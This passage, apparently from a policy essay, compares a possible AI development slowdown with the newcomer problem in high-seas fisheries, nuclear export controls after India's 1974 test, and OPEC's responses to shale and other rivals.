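A coastal state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore, but any country's ships may fish on the high seas beyond. Straddling stocks are fish populations that live on both sides of that limit. According to the UN's food agency, FAO, the diplomats who finished the law of the sea treaty in 1982 expected little trouble from these stocks. They believed that only a tenth of the world's commercial fish resources lay on the high seas. By the early 1990s, the stocks had become a serious problem.

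Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro described one reason in *The Management of High Seas Fisheries* (1993). Rebuilding a fish stock means catching less for several years. If newcomers may claim a share once the stock has recovered, the countries that cut their catch may lose more than they gain. Economists call this the new member problem.

Suppose two founders share a depleted fish stock, and each must give up catches worth 30 to rebuild it. The rebuilt stock then yields an extra 10 a year forever, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.9 if recovery is quick enough to ignore the wait. Everyone who fishes the stock takes an equal share.

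| Newcomers | Value of each share | Each founder's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | −5 |
| 3 | 20 | −10 |

Once the founders expect two newcomers, neither wants to rebuild the fish stock, although rebuilding would still earn the four countries a total of 40. Punishing the other founder for overfishing would not help, because neither founder would gain from conserving even if they fully trusted each other.

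Kaitala and Munro later suggested that newcomers might have to buy quota from the founders. In the example with two newcomers, a fee of between 5 and 25 from each would leave everybody better off. Making newcomers wait could also work. If they had no share for the first three years, each founder's share would be worth about 32, just enough to justify the cost of 30.

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 adopted a weaker solution. Where a regional organisation manages a stock, only its members and other states that accept its conservation rules may fish it. The organisation must let in any state with a "real interest" in the fishery, but when members decide a newcomer's share, they can consider the condition of the stock, existing catches and the newcomer's contribution to conservation. Parties may board and inspect one another's fishing vessels on the high seas.

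The agreement gave newcomers a reason to join but did not settle how much they should get, and it binds only the states that accept it. In 1999 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization warned prospective members that it had already allocated most of its stocks. Such a warning protects the founders but gives newcomers little reason to cooperate.

The mackerel fishery shows how hard the bargaining can be. When mackerel moved into Icelandic waters in the late 2000s, Iceland's annual catch rose from almost nothing to over 100,000 tonnes within a few years. Iceland and the established fishing countries could not agree on shares, so they set separate quotas that together often exceeded scientific advice. The dispute arose without any short-run players, since every party was a permanent state with an interest in the stock's future.

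AI incumbents could face a similar problem. If a slowdown made customers and governments trust AI more, newcomers would share the benefit without having slowed down themselves. Requiring newcomers to pay for the same tests and safeguards as the incumbents would work somewhat like an entry fee.

### Nuclear trade after India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. The test showed the established suppliers that civilian exports could help a newcomer build a bomb.

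Seven nuclear supplier countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, began meeting in London in 1975. By 1978 the group had 15 members and had published common export guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, as it became known, has no treaty and no power to punish members. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. This makes it one of the closest historical parallels to voluntary restraint among AI incumbents, though its members discuss their rules openly and can back them with national law.

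Suppliers did become more cautious. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan then relied on uranium enrichment. The engineer A. Q. Khan had brought centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, 24 years after India's first explosion. Withholding supplies had slowed both programmes and made them more expensive, but did not stop them.

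Gaps in the lists helped other buyers. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned how much Iraq's secret weapons programme had relied on equipment with ordinary industrial uses. The suppliers had not held a full meeting for 13 years. In 1992 they extended their controls to such equipment and agreed to require international inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities before major exports.

Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export controls are a form of joint restraint among sellers, and a former buyer can undermine them by becoming a seller. Chip controls would face the same problem if Chinese companies began exporting large numbers of advanced chips.

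In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, the country that had prompted their policy, from the requirement for full inspections, so it could buy civilian nuclear technology without giving up its weapons. The exemption was very valuable to exporters and to the American government, which wanted closer relations with India. It also showed later newcomers that a state could refuse full inspections for decades and still gain access to nuclear trade.

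Suppliers' restraint is only part of the reason that just nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances and many governments' lack of interest in the bomb also limited its spread. R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, so export controls restrain them less than their own political choices do.

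### Tolerate, fight, admit or deny supplies

| Response | Examples | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | OPEC and shale before 2014 | a newcomer that was still small, and incumbents willing to give up sales |
| Fight | shipping cartels; OPEC from 2014 | deeper reserves than the newcomer's, and a newcomer that could not cut its costs |
| Admit | bromine, potash and diamonds; fisheries organisations | a share large enough for the newcomer and small enough for the founders |
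| Deny supplies | Nuclear Suppliers Group | few sellers, cooperation from nearly all of them, and a product that was hard to make |

Tolerating shale producers cost OPEC more as their output grew. In Behar and Ritz's model, OPEC cuts its own output by at least half a barrel for every barrel that newcomers add, which keeps the price from falling as far. AI incumbents can't offset a newcomer's progress in this way, since slowing down further would only help a racing newcomer catch up.

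Fighting a newcomer worked best when it was over quickly. A shipping line could exhaust a weak rival in three months, while OPEC's campaign lasted two years and left its rivals more efficient. AI developers can also become more efficient quickly, as Moonshot reported doing with Kimi K3, so trying to outspend a newcomer could make it more efficient too.

A group can admit a newcomer only if somebody can accept on the newcomer's behalf. Governments could join OPEC+ or a fisheries organisation, but nobody could speak for the whole shale industry. In AI, a company such as Meta could join a slowdown, but nobody could accept for a scattered group of developers working from published weights.

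Denying supplies requires the least cooperation from the newcomer, which never has to agree to anything, but the most from sellers, who lose business whenever they refuse a sale. In the nuclear case, it delayed newcomers.

### Where the comparisons fail

Countries that share fish or oil are dividing a limited supply, so when Iceland lands a tonne of mackerel, Norway cannot catch the same fish. AI developers can copy knowledge without using it up, so if a newcomer learns to build a model as capable as the incumbents', they still have theirs. Any number of developers can therefore stop at the same level of capability, and admitting one more would mainly take customers from the incumbents.

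Copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. A fisheries organisation can reduce quotas and hope that the stock recovers, and an oil producer can close its wells, but nobody can ration a published method or make developers forget it. Nuclear trade is the closest comparison here, because Khan could sell the same centrifuge design several times. A chip, like a barrel of oil, can be in only one place at a time, so controls on chips are more likely to work than controls on research.

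Governments also have more reason to support a safety slowdown than a cartel, because the slowdown is meant to protect the public and a successful cartel harms it. Antitrust indictments ended 18 percent of the cartels in Suslow's sample, while a group of Japanese export cartels with active state support lasted ten years on average, the longest of any of the large samples. An AI slowdown with government support might therefore last longer than the record of illegal cartels suggests. But cartel members keep the extra profit from their restraint, whereas much of the benefit of safer AI would go to people outside the companies. That gives developers less reason to maintain a slowdown unless they also fear for their own businesses.

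Partial restraint also achieves less in AI than in oil. OPEC+ produces less than half of the world's oil but can still influence the price, because each barrel it withholds reduces total supply. An AI slowdown achieves much less if even one leading developer keeps racing.
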